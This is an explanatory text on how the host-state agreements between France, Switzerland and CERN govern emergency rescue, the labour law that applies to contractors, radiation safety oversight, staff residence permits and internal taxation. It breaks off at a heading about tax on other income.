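France, Switzerland and CERN signed an agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2016), on 8 December 2016, and it entered into force on 15 August 2017. CERN judges how serious an emergency is and, if CERN needs help, calls the rescue service of the country where the emergency is happening.

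A host state's rescue service may also enter the site without being called if a fire, serious accident or similar event needs immediate action and endangers people or the host states' security. In that case the agreement treats the Director-General as having already consented, an exception to the entry rule that doesn't apply to police officers.

CERN normally commands a rescue operation on its site. A host state takes over if it believes its own security is at risk, if CERN can't lead, or for any other reason it gives CERN. The last ground is so broad that CERN's command in effect depends on the host state's agreement. Whoever leads must consult the others about methods. This matters because firefighters may not know what a laboratory machine contains or how their work could damage it.

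Each party to the rescue agreement pays its own costs and generally gives up claims against the others for damage caused by rescue crews or injuries to crew members. The party in command compensates outsiders. These rules don't cover deliberate harm or gross negligence. If the parties can't settle a disagreement, even with help from the President of the CERN Council, any of them may take it to a single arbitrator. This gives the hosts and CERN a common tribunal, but only for disputes about this agreement.

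The two states still had to amend Annex 1 to give crews the legal protection that police had, and they agreed to do so in letters of March and May 2017. The new Article 3 lets rescue and emergency medical services cross the border in an emergency, either at the Director-General's request or on their own initiative. The French Parliament had to approve the amendment because it affected which courts could hear cases, so it entered into force only on 31 October 2019. For about two years, crews worked under joint rules without the full protection meant to accompany them.

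A smaller gap seems to remain because the 2016 agreement covers more of the site than Annex 1. The agreement covers all of CERN's fenced land and underground installations, including the LHC tunnel, but the annex still covers only the older land around Meyrin, because the 2017 letters didn't change that limit. If French firefighters entered the Swiss part of the LHC tunnel away from Meyrin, the 2016 agreement would settle command, costs and most questions of damage, but the annex's rules on criminal trials and legal protection apparently wouldn't apply.

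### How often outside crews come

CERN's own fire and rescue service handles nearly every emergency on the site. Saury presented the French Senate with figures from the fire services of Geneva and the French department of Ain for the years just before and after the 2016 agreement took effect.

| Type of intervention | Ain, 2016 | Ain, 2017 | Geneva, 2016 | Geneva, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire reinforcement | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
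| Help to people | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Technological risk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bomb disposal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

CERN requested all the French interventions except the one for technological risk, which was a pollution clean-up. It requested none of the Swiss ones. Swiss police called Geneva's crews for bomb disposal, and the other Swiss interventions followed calls to the canton's emergency centre.

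The two countries carried out no joint operations in those years, and neither sent a crew across the border to replace the other's. The increase in French interventions in 2017 is too small to show that the new agreement caused it.

CERN's fire and rescue service might need outside help in a large accident. It had 57 firefighters and medical staff in 2018, according to the Sénat bill, compared with 152 professional firefighters in Geneva's service. Ain's service had 332 professionals and 2,753 volunteers, although they covered a whole department. The three services now train together, including for radioactive hazards and for long searches with breathing equipment.

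## Which labour law covers contractors who work on both sides of the border?

CERN hires outside companies to clean its buildings, guard its gates, maintain its lifts and deliver its post. In its bill *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation du protocole d'amendement de la convention* (Assemblée nationale, 2012), the French government estimated that about a hundred companies worked permanently on the site, with around a thousand employees. These companies don't share CERN's immunities. Ordinary labour law applies to them, and under the territoriality principle, the applicable law changed at the border.

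CERN gave the example of a painter who finishes a wall in one of the restaurants, then crosses the road to paint a door at the Computer Centre. The painter is now in another country, with different rules on working hours, leave and public holidays. A guard who patrols the whole Meyrin site could cross the border several times in a shift. In principle, the employer had to record the time worked in each country and apply that country's rules to it.

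Some employers did not follow the labour rules. The Swiss Federal Council admitted in its *Message portant approbation des accords conclus avec la France et le CERN* (2012) that the practical difficulties tempted companies to cut corners, and that both states had trouble checking on them. The canton of Geneva, which supervises the local labour market, called the system unmanageable.

### From strikes to negotiations

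Contractors' workers had been in dispute with their employers at CERN since at least the 1970s. *Travailleurs sous-traitants et statutaires victimes de dangereuses négligences au CERN* (Pidoux and El Hsissen, 2021) reconstructs one case from a French union official's archives. In May 1977 Nordelektro, a Danish company working for CERN, hired a worker who lived in France. The worker discovered that Nordelektro had not registered them with French social security, complained, and was dismissed in October. In January 1980 a French court ruled the dismissal unjustified and ordered the company to pay compensation and the missing contributions. But Nordelektro had meanwhile moved its seat to Geneva, and Pidoux and El Hsissen found no record that it ever paid. CERN maintained that the dispute did not concern it, since it hadn't employed the worker.

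Strikes and demonstrations regularly brought CERN's work to a halt, according to the Conseil fédéral suisse. The workers wanted CERN to make its contractors obey French and Swiss law. Lalive d'Epinay (2002), in *Le CERN sous le feu des syndicats*, reported that French and Swiss unions were also criticizing CERN for outsourcing maintenance and cleaning jobs to save money for the LHC. A clearer rule on labour law wouldn't have settled that dispute, because it was about jobs.

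On 21 January 2003, CERN's Director-General asked the French and Swiss representatives to the United Nations in Geneva to look again at the contractors' legal position. The unions suspended their strikes when they learned that the governments were negotiating.

This was CERN's second attempt. It had first raised the problem in June 1994, a joint working group had recommended a Franco-Swiss treaty in 1996, and CERN's lawyers had written a draft in 1998.

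### The rejected options

The unions wanted a single labour code for the whole CERN site, which would have been the fairest option in the sense that everyone there would have had the same rights. But French and Swiss rules on pay and working hours were far apart, and the negotiators doubted that they could find a compromise that employers, unions and both countries' authorities would accept within a reasonable time. The code would also have needed updating whenever either country changed its law.

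Another option was to apply the law of the country where the company had its seat. This was simple to administer, but it let employers choose the law by opening an office on whichever side of the border had the cheaper rules. Nordelektro made a similar move to Geneva, though nobody seems to know why. Using the company's seat also did not settle which law applied to companies based in neither country.

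The negotiators then considered applying in full the labour law of the country where most of the work would take place. Geneva's representatives preferred this version because it was easier to understand and apply. France couldn't accept it under EU rules, so the two governments still chose the country by where most of the work would take place, but applied its law only to a list of subjects. They took the list from existing law on posted workers, meaning employees whose company sends them to work temporarily in another country. An EU directive of 1996 already guaranteed such workers the host country's minimum standards on these subjects, and Switzerland had similar legislation.

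Geneva's employers supported the compromise as long as it applied only at CERN. The canton's union federation was less enthusiastic but agreed that it improved on the existing system. After the unions raised questions, the negotiators added a promise that CERN would help keep unions and employers informed about how the agreement was working.

### Why France needed permission from the European Commission

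The drafts were ready by the end of 2006, and France notified the European Commission in 2007. As an EU member, France could no longer freely make treaties on which country's law governs a contract. The Commission considered this subject to be under the EU's authority, and in November 2008 it asked France to keep the status quo and not conclude the agreements.

Several EU member states wanted to keep some power to make treaties of this kind with countries outside the EU, and in July 2009 the EU adopted a regulation that let them ask the Commission for permission. France applied under this procedure that December. The Commission gave its permission on 19 March 2010, noting that CERN's situation was unusual and that the agreements had a clearly limited scope.

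France, Switzerland and CERN signed the texts on 18 October 2010. Both parliaments then approved them, and the rules entered into force in January 2014, nearly twenty years after CERN first complained. They apply only to contracts that CERN put out to tender after that date.

### How CERN chooses the law

CERN isn't a party to the 1965 Convention between its hosts, so there are two instruments. France and Switzerland used a protocol to add the new rule and a second annex to the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement*. In a separate tripartite agreement, its first with both hosts, CERN agreed to apply the rule. The text is in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2012).

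Before inviting bids for a service contract that covers both sides of the border, CERN must estimate where most of the work will take place. CERN calls this foreseeable preponderant share the "4P", after its French initials. If CERN expects 60% of the work to be in Switzerland and 40% in France, Swiss law applies to the whole contract.

Annex 2 gives CERN five ways to measure the share. The Conseil fédéral suisse suggested which contracts each might suit.

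| Criterion | Suitable contracts |
|---|---|
| Location of workstations | Guarding and access control |
| Expected number and length of services | Demolition, masonry, plumbing, fencing |
| Number of installations or components | Maintenance of lifts, heating and fire detectors |
| Number or floor area of premises | Cleaning, painting, gardening |
| Number of distribution points | Mail delivery |

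CERN may use one criterion or several, but it must base its decision on objective facts it can count or measure. It announces this decision in the invitation to tender, so every bidder calculates its price under the same pay rules.

The choice then lasts until the contract ends. CERN normally awards service contracts for three years and may extend recurring work by up to four more, so one estimate can determine which labour law applies for seven years.

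If the preponderant share moves to the other country after CERN has received the bids but before the contract is signed, CERN must hold a new tender. After signature, the tripartite agreement requires CERN to ensure that the actual share matches the estimate, but it has no rule for cases where the two differ. CERN tells contractors in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the applicable law stays the same, but that it would hold a new tender if the change had a long-term effect on the share.

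### What the chosen law covers

The chosen country's rules apply to seven subjects:

- maximum working time and minimum rest;
- minimum paid leave and public holidays;
- minimum pay, including overtime;
- the conditions for supplying temporary agency workers;
- health, safety and hygiene at work;
- protection for pregnant women, new mothers, children and young people;
- equal treatment of men and women, and other rules against discrimination.

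The rules may come from legislation or from a collective agreement between unions and employers that the state has made generally binding. Workers also keep any better terms already in their employment contracts when their company signs with CERN.

The list does not cover hiring, suspension, dismissal, staff representation, social insurance or tax, so the ordinary rules still determine which country's law governs them. CERN's *Law Applicable to Contractors' Personnel* puts these matters under the law of the contractor's country of origin, but Annex 2 of the treaty, which prevails, refers to the ordinary rules and the territoriality principle. The difference could matter a good deal to a worker dismissed by a foreign company.

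CERN's current guide for companies (2025) leaves out the reference to the country of origin. But it appears to make an exception for health and safety on operations that need a formal coordination plan, applying the law of the place where the work happens. Annex 2 has no such exception, though CERN would understandably want one set of safety rules for everyone on the same building site.

### Subcontractors, permits and inspectors

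A subcontractor that works on both sides of the border must follow the same law as the main contractor, but Annex 2 doesn't apply to a subcontractor that works on only one side. A company with a Swiss-law contract could therefore hire a subcontractor just for the French buildings, and French minimum pay would apply there, unless CERN's contract prevented it. The Swiss Federal Council was too optimistic when it concluded from the rule that companies can't use subcontractors to change the applicable law.

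If foreign workers need a work permit, the company applies only to the country with the preponderant share of the work. The permit covers the whole CERN site, but only for that contract. If that country doesn't require a permit, the company doesn't need one from the other either. Residence permits still follow the territoriality principle.

For contracts with a Swiss majority, Canton de Genève's *Travailleurs détachés* (2017) describes the notification and permit rules. Companies from most EU countries can usually notify the authorities online of jobs lasting less than 90 days. They must do so at least eight days before the work starts, and in trades such as cleaning and security the duty applies from a worker's first day. For longer jobs, the company needs a permit for each worker, including a "GCern" permit valid only for the authorized work at CERN. Companies from outside Europe need permission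 even for short jobs, and the canton will normally consider only highly skilled workers.

CERN still lists this 2017 note among its guidance for contractors. The note treats the United Kingdom as an EU country and describes limits on Croatian companies that were due to end by 2023, so contractors would be wise to check with the canton before relying on it.

Labour inspectors and immigration police from each country may check across the whole site whether companies are obeying that country's law. They follow their own procedures but must respect CERN's rights under its agreements with the host states. The country whose law applies to the contract prosecutes any breach, even if it happened on the other side of the border.

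In Geneva, joint committees of unions and employers also inspect companies and can fine them, demand back pay and, in some cases, stop work. Inspectors may ask for pay slips and proof of workers' qualifications, according to Canton de Genève (2026). The Confédération suisse says fines for breaking Swiss rules on posted workers can reach 30,000 francs.

The 1973 letters limit the Convention's original annex to the older land around Meyrin. The 2010 protocol replaced "the Annex" in those letters with "Annexes 1 and 2". Read literally, this would exclude Prévessin from the new labour rules as well as from the original annex. It was probably a drafting error, because Annex 2 refers throughout to the whole site and CERN's guide includes Prévessin.

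### A cleaning contract with 62% of its floor area in France

Suppose CERN wants a company to clean 50,000 square metres of floor, 31,000 in France and 19,000 in Switzerland, and chooses floor area as the criterion. The French share is 62%, so French law governs the seven subjects for every worker on the contract.

The company assigns three cleaners to the Meyrin site. Anna works only on the French side, Bruno only on the Swiss side, and Chloé on both. All three must get at least French minimum pay and the five weeks' leave guaranteed by French law, instead of the four under Swiss law. The French rules on public holidays also apply to all three. Those rules cover 14 July, when CERN is open, but not the Jeûne genevois, a Geneva holiday in September when CERN is closed.

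Bruno cleans only on the Swiss side, but French employment conditions apply to him. If CERN had hired a separate company for the Swiss buildings alone, he would have been entitled to Swiss minimum pay, which is generally much higher, for the same work.

Other parts of their employment still depend on the ordinary rules. If the company dismisses Bruno, Swiss law would normally apply, because he works in Switzerland. Chloé's case is harder because a court would probably try to work out where she habitually works, a kind of question that doesn't arise for pay and hours under the 2010 agreements. Social insurance and tax have their own rules, and a different country's law may apply to them.

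If, before the tender, CERN replaced 7,000 square metres of French offices in the contract with the same area in Switzerland, the French share would fall to 24,000 square metres, or 48%.

| Matter | 62% in France | 48% in France |
|---|---|---|
| The seven listed subjects | French law for all three cleaners | Swiss law for all three cleaners |
| Work permits, if necessary | French authorities | Swiss authorities |
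| Prosecution of breaches | French authorities | Swiss authorities |
| Hiring, dismissal and staff representation | Ordinary rules | No change |
| Social insurance and tax | Ordinary rules | No change |
| Residence permits | Country where the worker lives | No change |

Anna now works entirely in France under Swiss pay rules, which presumably benefits her. If CERN made the same change after signing the contract, all three cleaners would stay under French law until the contract ended or CERN held a new tender.

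A fall from 62% to 51% would not have affected any of them, but a further fall to 49% would have changed the pay rules for everyone. Annex 2 does not cover an exact 50% split.

### Is this better than the old system?

These agreements probably benefit most people. A cleaner can find out in advance which minimum wage applies, and an inspector can check it without working out which side of the border the cleaner was on at a given time. Companies can't change which rules apply by moving their offices. If the agreements had covered Nordelektro, its move to Geneva would not have changed the minimum pay it owed, although a French judgment might still have been hard to enforce.

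Which country's labour law applies depends on the contract, not the company, so a company with two CERN contracts may have to use French rules for one and Swiss rules for the other. Two of its cleaners could then do similar work in the same building for different pay.

CERN also has more discretion than the word "objective" might suggest. The criterion for cleaning is the number or floor area of premises, and these two measures can point to different countries. A few large halls in France may have more floor area than dozens of small offices in Switzerland. Floor area also doesn't always reflect the amount of work, since a storage hall needs much less cleaning than the same area of toilets and kitchens. A contract with 62% of its floor area in France could easily require more hours of work in Switzerland.

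CERN pays for the contract, and lower minimum pay should mean lower bids, so CERN has a financial reason to prefer the criterion that leads to the law with the lower minimum. That doesn't mean it has ever done so, and both host states can object. If talks fail, either state can take CERN to a single arbitrator. Either can also end the tripartite agreement with twelve months' notice, though existing contracts would continue as before.

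Workers and unions can't use that arbitration procedure. Under Article 6 of the tripartite agreement, they also can't hold CERN liable if it gave the contractor the right information and the contractor then broke the rules. They have to pursue the employer or complain to the inspectors. This is close to CERN's position on Nordelektro, except that CERN now has to name the applicable law at the start.

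The protection for existing terms also covers only employment contracts that are already running when a company signs with CERN. A cleaner on Swiss pay therefore keeps it if the same employer wins a new contract under French law. If a different company wins, the cleaner may need a new job and a new employment contract. CERN tells the staff who manage its service contracts to refer a new contractor only to the applicable law, and not to advise it to keep the previous company's workers. Unless that law requires the new company to take over the workforce, the cleaner may have to accept the new minimum pay or leave.

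## Who regulates radiation safety in a machine that lies in two countries?

The circulating beams in a particle accelerator give off prompt radiation, which stops when the operators switch the beams off. The beams also make nearby metal, air and water radioactive, and this induced radioactivity remains afterwards. Maintenance crews therefore need protection even when the machine is off, and some discarded parts are radioactive waste.

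A proton in the LHC passes through France and Switzerland about 11,000 times a second. The territoriality principle, under which each state applies its own law on its own territory, works reasonably well for a theft. But the two states can't use it to decide separately when the beam is safe to switch on, because the beam can't be on in one country and off in the other.

### Three agreements for one group of machines

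Until 2011, CERN dealt with each host separately. It had agreements on radiation protection with France (1972) and Switzerland (1993), and another with France, from 2000, on the safety of the LHC and the SPS. Radiation protection limits people's exposure in normal operation, while safety also includes preventing accidents.

*Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007) describes France's review of the LHC from CERN's side. CERN submitted an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, asked a technical institute, IRSN, to examine them. The review lasted more than two years and involved about 300 pages of faxes. CERN and the French experts agreed on all the major points, and IRSN made no formal recommendations, which Roy called a first.

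Switzerland's Federal Office of Public Health (OFSP) followed all this closely, but it depended on what CERN and the French authorities told it. It therefore had a much smaller part in reviewing the machine, a quarter of which was in Switzerland.

*Rejets radioactifs et environnement du CERN en 2004* (Vojtyla and Wittekind, 2005) reports that CERN, IRSN and OFSP all measured radioactivity around the site, and that the two national bodies did so independently of CERN. This duplication was useful. It was harder to justify applying different rules on the French and Swiss parts of the site when, as CERN (2010) told its Council, the facilities were technically a single unit.

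CERN also didn't want a national licence. France has a strict licensing system for what it calls basic nuclear installations. Roy insisted that CERN wasn't one, and complained that people still asked too often what that system required. He thought an international organization should never agree to follow a national licensing scheme. A new agreement would have to give both regulators a proper role without making either CERN's licensing authority.

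ASN and OFSP represented their governments in the working group that drafted the tripartite agreement. France, Switzerland and CERN signed it on 15 November 2010. It entered into force on 16 September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011), and replaced all three earlier agreements. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) called it the first common legal basis for the two hosts' oversight of CERN. It covers the whole CERN site and both existing and future installations, so it would presumably apply to the Future Circular Collider.

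### CERN writes the rules and both authorities certify them

Under the new agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN, CERN has the main responsibility for safety and writes its own rules. It must take account of both host states' laws, EU law and international standards.

CERN then submits its rules to ASN and OFSP for certification, a written statement that the rules give guarantees equivalent to those of the authorities' national regulations. The authorities must also consider CERN's operating needs and interests.

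CERN's radiation protection rules can be equivalent to the EU directive's without being identical. *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection* (Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, 2016) lists a CERN-specific dose limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year for members of the public, while the directive allows 1 millisievert. For workers, CERN used the directive's annual limit of 20 millisieverts but aimed to keep each person's dose below 3.

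The agreement doesn't cover the case where one authority certifies a rule and the other refuses. CERN probably needs both to agree, because there is no majority vote and each authority compares CERN's rules with its own country's. In practice, CERN may have to meet the stricter national standard wherever the two differ, which is a reasonable tradeoff for having one set of rules.

National law can still change what CERN has to do. In 2016 Switzerland was preparing new limits below which material no longer counts as radioactive. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues reported that the limit for cobalt-60, which forms in steel, would fall from 1 becquerel per gram to 0.1. A steel part with 0.5 becquerels of cobalt-60 per gram and nothing else radioactive would have been below the old limit but at five times the new one. CERN was already developing more sensitive measurements to prepare for the change.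 The tripartite agreement requires the authorities to tell CERN about significant changes in national law so that it can adapt its own rules.

Certification also covers safety documents for individual machines. CERN must provide an impact study and a preliminary safety file when it designs a new facility, then a fuller file and operating rules before the machine starts. It provides a final version after the start, once it has answered the authorities' comments. It must also submit documents before major changes or dismantling.

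The agreement does not explicitly require a machine to stay off until both authorities have certified its file. CERN would be unwise to start a machine without certification, but the lack of an explicit requirement is a real difference from an ordinary licence.

### Meetings, visits and a single site for radioactive materials

Representatives of ASN, OFSP and CERN must meet at least twice a year, and any of the three can call a meeting. CERN organizes the meetings and drafts the minutes, which become the official record of decisions once the others approve them.

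The two authorities also visit the site, together or separately. They propose dates and subjects, and all three parties agree on the programme in advance, although extra visits are possible if needed. After each visit the authorities send a follow-up letter, and CERN must respond to any observations or requests in it.

The word "visit" is consistent with CERN's inviolability, since officials still need its consent to enter. France obtained stronger rights at ITER, the international fusion project in southern France. If French authorities find anomalies there, the headquarters agreement lets them assume they have consent to enter for inspections until ITER has made all the required corrections (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008). CERN's radiation agreement has no such rule.

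CERN must immediately declare any significant event to the French and Swiss authorities, using the International Nuclear Event Scale. It also measures site workers' radiation doses and sends the results to both countries for their national registers. Each country therefore has a complete record of a worker's doses, whichever side of the border they worked on.

For radioactive materials, the agreement mostly treats the site as one place. CERN can move a radioactive magnet from the French side of Meyrin to a workshop on the Swiss side under its own procedures, as long as the magnet stays off public roads. On public roads, European rules on dangerous goods apply, with special exemptions for CERN. Importing or exporting radioactive materials requires a permit from the national authorities, and each authority must take the other's permits into account, which seems weaker than a duty to accept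 them.

### Dividing the waste

France and Switzerland dispose of CERN's radioactive waste through their own national systems. Under the agreement between the two countries and CERN, CERN prepares a study proposing a destination for each type of waste, and all three parties must approve the choice. The agreement doesn't divide the waste by where it came from, so a part from the French section of the tunnel may end up in Switzerland.

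The division has to be fair in quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. One country might take a large volume of slightly radioactive scrap and the other a few highly radioactive parts. But the study must also aim for the best technical and economic solution, which can conflict with fairness. For example, sending nearly everything to one country might be cheaper but wouldn't be fair. The agreement has no formula for deciding, so the hosts have to negotiate.

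CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* shows that the stored waste fell by about 14% between 2019 and 2024, then rose by about 4% in 2025, when CERN received more than it disposed of. These totals don't show how much each country took.

### Disputes and the power to ask for a suspension

If the parties can't settle a dispute themselves, they take it to the President of the CERN Council, who may mediate or refer it to the Council. The President isn't fully neutral between CERN and a host, because the Council governs CERN, but both hosts have votes there. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Any party can leave the agreement with three years' notice.

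This procedure could take months, which would be far too slow if a host state thought one of CERN's machines was dangerous. Article 10 therefore preserves each government's right to protect its security by taking appropriate measures, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities".

Article 10 doesn't say that CERN has to comply. The signed text, which is in French, uses *demande*, the same word it uses for the authorities' requests after a visit. CERN has to respond to those requests, but the agreement doesn't explicitly oblige it to do what they ask.

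However, a request is only one example of what a host may do. Article 10 preserves the hosts' wider rights under their older agreements with CERN. Article 26 of Switzerland's 1955 agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche*, puts the country's security precautions above the rest of the agreement, including the articles that keep Swiss officials out of CERN's buildings and protect its property from interference. If CERN refused to stop a machine that was a real danger to Geneva, the Swiss government could probably send officials in or have the power cut off.

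CERN must also cooperate with Switzerland to prevent its activities from harming Swiss security. It has the same duty to France under Article XXII of the status agreement, which Taittinger summarized for the French Senate in 1972. CERN would find it hard to refuse a well-founded request without breaching that duty. It would have a much better case for refusing a request unrelated to any danger from its work, such as one meant to pressure it in a budget dispute.

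So a request isn't formally an order, but in a real emergency the difference would be small.

This power belongs to the two governments, not to ASN or OFSP. Article 10 concerns only *sécurité*, the security of the state, which the French text distinguishes from *sûreté*, the technical safety of the facilities. A serious release of radioactivity could affect both, while a faulty door lock would normally be handled in a follow-up letter.

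Switzerland must consult CERN about protecting CERN's interests, though apparently not about whether to act. The two might discuss, for example, how to shut down a machine without damaging it. Taittinger's summary of the French article mentions no similar duty for France. The 2010 agreement requires all three parties to act in good faith and keep one another informed, but this may add little, because nothing in the agreement affects the hosts' security rights.

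Under Article V of the hosts' 1965 treaty, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement*, each state takes the security measures it judges necessary. It may consult the other state and CERN, but it doesn't need the other's permission. Switzerland could therefore ask CERN to stop the LHC without asking France first. If CERN agreed, the beam would stop in France too, so each host has some bargaining power over the whole machine.

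### How the system has worked since 2011

The French regulator's recent reports describe two joint visits a year. In 2025 ASN merged with IRSN to form ASNR, which has continued the visits. The subjects below come from ASN's *Super synchrotron à protons (SPS)* (2024) and the annual reports of ASN and ASNR.

| Year | First subject | Second subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Highly radioactive sources | Transport of radioactive substances | Satisfactory |
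| 2024 | Protecting workers from radiation | Periodic inspections and tests | Satisfactory |
| 2025 | Access to areas with a radiation risk | Emergency management, with an exercise | Satisfactory |

This is good evidence that the two regulators work together, but weaker evidence about how demanding they are, because the reports give CERN only a few sentences a year and don't explain what the inspectors checked or asked CERN to change. Both annual reports repeat that CERN isn't directly subject to French or Swiss regulations but must follow best practice.

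ASN and OFSP also took part in a 2014 emergency exercise, according to CERN's *Visite CDSE-LAB* (2024). The exercise simulated a fire and explosion of a radioactive target at ISOLDE, a CERN facility that produces beams of radioactive atoms.

Reported events are harder to assess. In May 2024, ASN's page on the SPS listed one inspection follow-up letter and no incident notices. But the page covers only one accelerator, and the agreement requires CERN to report events to the authorities, not to the public.

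Workers' doses are more informative. In 2014, during a long shutdown for maintenance, only one of 9,580 people monitored exceeded CERN's target of 3 millisieverts, according to Forkel-Wirth and colleagues, and that person received less than 4. In 2006, six of about 6,000 received 3 or more. The tripartite agreement probably contributed little to the decline, since the number had already fallen to two by 2007 and zero by 2010.

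The French regulator's entries on CERN for 2023 to 2025 mention no request to suspend a facility.

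## Where may CERN staff live, and who taxes and insures them?

Residence permits, tax and insurance at CERN depend mostly on who employs a person and where that person lives, whereas police powers and labour law depend largely on where on the site something happens. An engineer who lives in France, for example, pays the same tax whether their desk is on the French or the Swiss side of the Meyrin site.

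Most staff can choose either country. In 2018 the French Senate put the share of CERN's personnel living in France at 70%.

People who work at CERN fall into groups with quite different rights. CERN employs, pays, taxes and insures its staff, fellows and graduates. Visiting scientists belong to CERN's "associated" personnel, and a university or research institute elsewhere usually pays their salaries. Contractors' workers aren't CERN personnel, so they get none of the cards or tax exemptions described below. They follow ordinary national rules, except for a special arrangement for their work permits.

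### Two cards from two foreign ministries

A CERN employee normally holds papers from both host states. The Swiss foreign ministry issues a legitimation card to people who work more than half time on a contract longer than three months. According to CERN, the card lets its holder live in Switzerland and confirms their immunity for official acts. Its type depends on rank, from a violet E card for the most junior grades to a pink B card for the Director-General. Swiss nationals get a green S card, but their family members get no card, and those who aren't Swiss need an ordinary permit.

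The French foreign ministry issues a special residence permit on similar conditions, but only to people who live in France, aren't French and weren't already long-term residents there. People with contracts of less than six months get a card without privileges. According to CERN's *French cards*, staff who live in Switzerland instead get a French certificate of their position, which isn't a residence permit. French citizens working for CERN generally get no card, but CERN gives their names to the ministry so that it will recognize their immunity.

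EU and Swiss citizens don't need a French residence permit, but they may ask for the special permit, for instance to drive a car with the green number plates that go with tax privileges. Other foreigners need the special permit and must first get a French long-stay visa marked for it, according to CERN's *Documents délivrés par le Ministère français des Affaires étrangères* (2015).

Staff and their families must apply to France for a special permit within two months of arriving. A spouse who misses the deadline counts as an ordinary resident and can no longer get the permit.

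Visiting scientists qualify for both cards only if they have a contract longer than three months and spend at least 55% of their time at CERN. According to CERN's *Stay in the Host-States*, non-Europeans who have a long contract but spend 5% to 50% of their time at CERN need a hosting agreement instead. People on short full-time contracts need one too.

Visiting scientists from outside Europe who have a Swiss employer must live in Switzerland. To live in France, they would need a Swiss cross-border permit, and the French special permit doesn't qualify them for one. A colleague of the same nationality who works directly for CERN can live in France.

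### Why the cards don't replace a passport

France and Switzerland belong to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have mostly stopped routine passport checks at their shared borders. People must still carry a passport or a recognized identity card when they cross. CERN's *Reminder* describes the French and Swiss cards held by CERN staff as residence permits, not identity documents. The Council of the European Union's *Carte de légitimation*, however, describes the Swiss card as proof of identity inside Switzerland, but not abroad.

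A non-European physicist who drives from Geneva to a supermarket in France therefore needs a passport and one of the two cards. The physicist can also use them together to visit other Schengen countries for up to 90 days without a visa.

Switzerland began issuing a new version of its legitimation card on 2 March 2026. It carries the words "residence permit", the holder's passport number, and a statement that the holder may enter the Schengen area with a valid travel document. This should help at airports where border officers don't recognize a Geneva diplomatic card. Old cards remain valid until their expiry date, and holders can't exchange them early, according to CERN's *New Swiss legitimation cards models as of 2 March 2026*.

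The EU's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps with a record of non-European visitors' biometric data and travel details. It started on 12 October 2025, as CERN's *Gradual rollout of the EES border system* (2025) announced, and has been fully operational since 10 April 2026. It covers short stays of up to 90 days in any 180, so it doesn't apply to people with either card or a long-stay visa. If a border officer registers a cardholder by mistake, the cardholder can ask the French or Swiss authorities to delete the record.

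The new border system (EES) affects new arrivals more, because France takes about six to eight weeks to issue its permit. CERN's *Entry into force of the EES border system* (2026) tells non-Europeans waiting for a card to make sure their long-stay visa allows several entries. A scientist who visits for a month with neither a card nor a long-stay visa goes through the EES like any tourist.

### What happens when the contract ends

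Switzerland automatically gives departing staff who live there two more months on their legitimation card, or two weeks for interns. CERN's *Rules applicable to members of personnel residing in Switzerland* explains that anyone who wants to stay longer must apply to the canton for an ordinary permit and show that they can support themselves.

EU citizens may then get a six-month permit to look for work, but other foreigners must find an employer willing to apply for them, and the canton accepts mainly highly qualified people who meet a need in the labour market. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *Information note on the continued stay in Switzerland* (2025) gives Geneva's guideline for sufficient means as about 3,070 francs a month for a single person and 4,460 for a couple.

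Staying in Switzerland is easier for staff who retire. Those of any nationality can apply to stay without working if they are at least 55 and have lived in Switzerland and worked for the organization for the previous five years, or ten if they retire early.

Years on a legitimation card also count towards permanent residence, but applicants have to know the local language. The 2025 note required spoken French at level A2, enough for simple everyday exchanges. CERN's June 2026 guide for departing staff (CERN, 2026) gives the requirement as B1, one level higher.

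In France, staff return the special permit when their contract ends, and CERN's guidance mentions no automatic grace period like the Swiss one. Non-Europeans who want to stay must contact the prefecture, the local office of the French state, two months beforehand. They also need a certificate from the foreign ministry showing that they have returned the special permit. Until they have a new permit, they may need a visa to re-enter France after a trip abroad.

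### CERN taxes its own salaries

CERN deducts an internal tax from the salaries and family benefits it pays, and keeps the money. In return, its staff don't pay national income tax on these payments. The system has applied since 1 January 2005, although the CERN Council didn't decide on it until that September, according to CERN's *Internal tax annual certificate / Individual annual statement*.

The 2004 protocol on CERN's privileges, published in the UK government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), contains this exchange in a single clause. It lets states deny their own citizens some privileges, such as importing furniture duty-free, but not the tax exemption. France and Switzerland, the two host states, reached much the same result separately.

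The Confédération suisse's *Echange de lettres du 11 juin 1955* (1955) originally limited the Swiss tax exemption to officials without Swiss nationality. The current Swiss Host State Act, in the translation on droit-bilingue.ch, allows an exemption for Swiss citizens only if their organization has an internal tax. CERN has one, so a Swiss physicist there can now have the same exemption as a German one.

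France used to make its citizens list their CERN pay on their tax returns. The Direction générale des finances publiques' *Calcul de l'impôt en fonction de la règle du « taux effectif »* (2012) explains that they no longer have to, because they now pay the internal tax. Equal treatment of nationals depends on each organization's agreement, and French citizens who work in France for the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund get no such exemption.

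Everyone at CERN who lives in France must file a French tax return, even if CERN is their only source of income. CERN's *Income tax declaration in France*, revised in June 2026, tells employees to leave out their CERN salary, tick box 8FV, and send in their internal tax certificate. They must also declare bank accounts outside France, including a Swiss account used only to receive their pay. Swiss citizens living in France who own property in Switzerland must file in both countries.

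Working at CERN does not exempt a visiting scientist's university salary from tax. A scientist who lives in France has to declare the salary there, and the tax treaty between France and the university's country determines which country may tax it. France may also tax a cost-of-living allowance that CERN pays on the university's behalf. Visiting scientists must not tick box 8FV for such income.

### Does the exempt salary raise the tax on other income?

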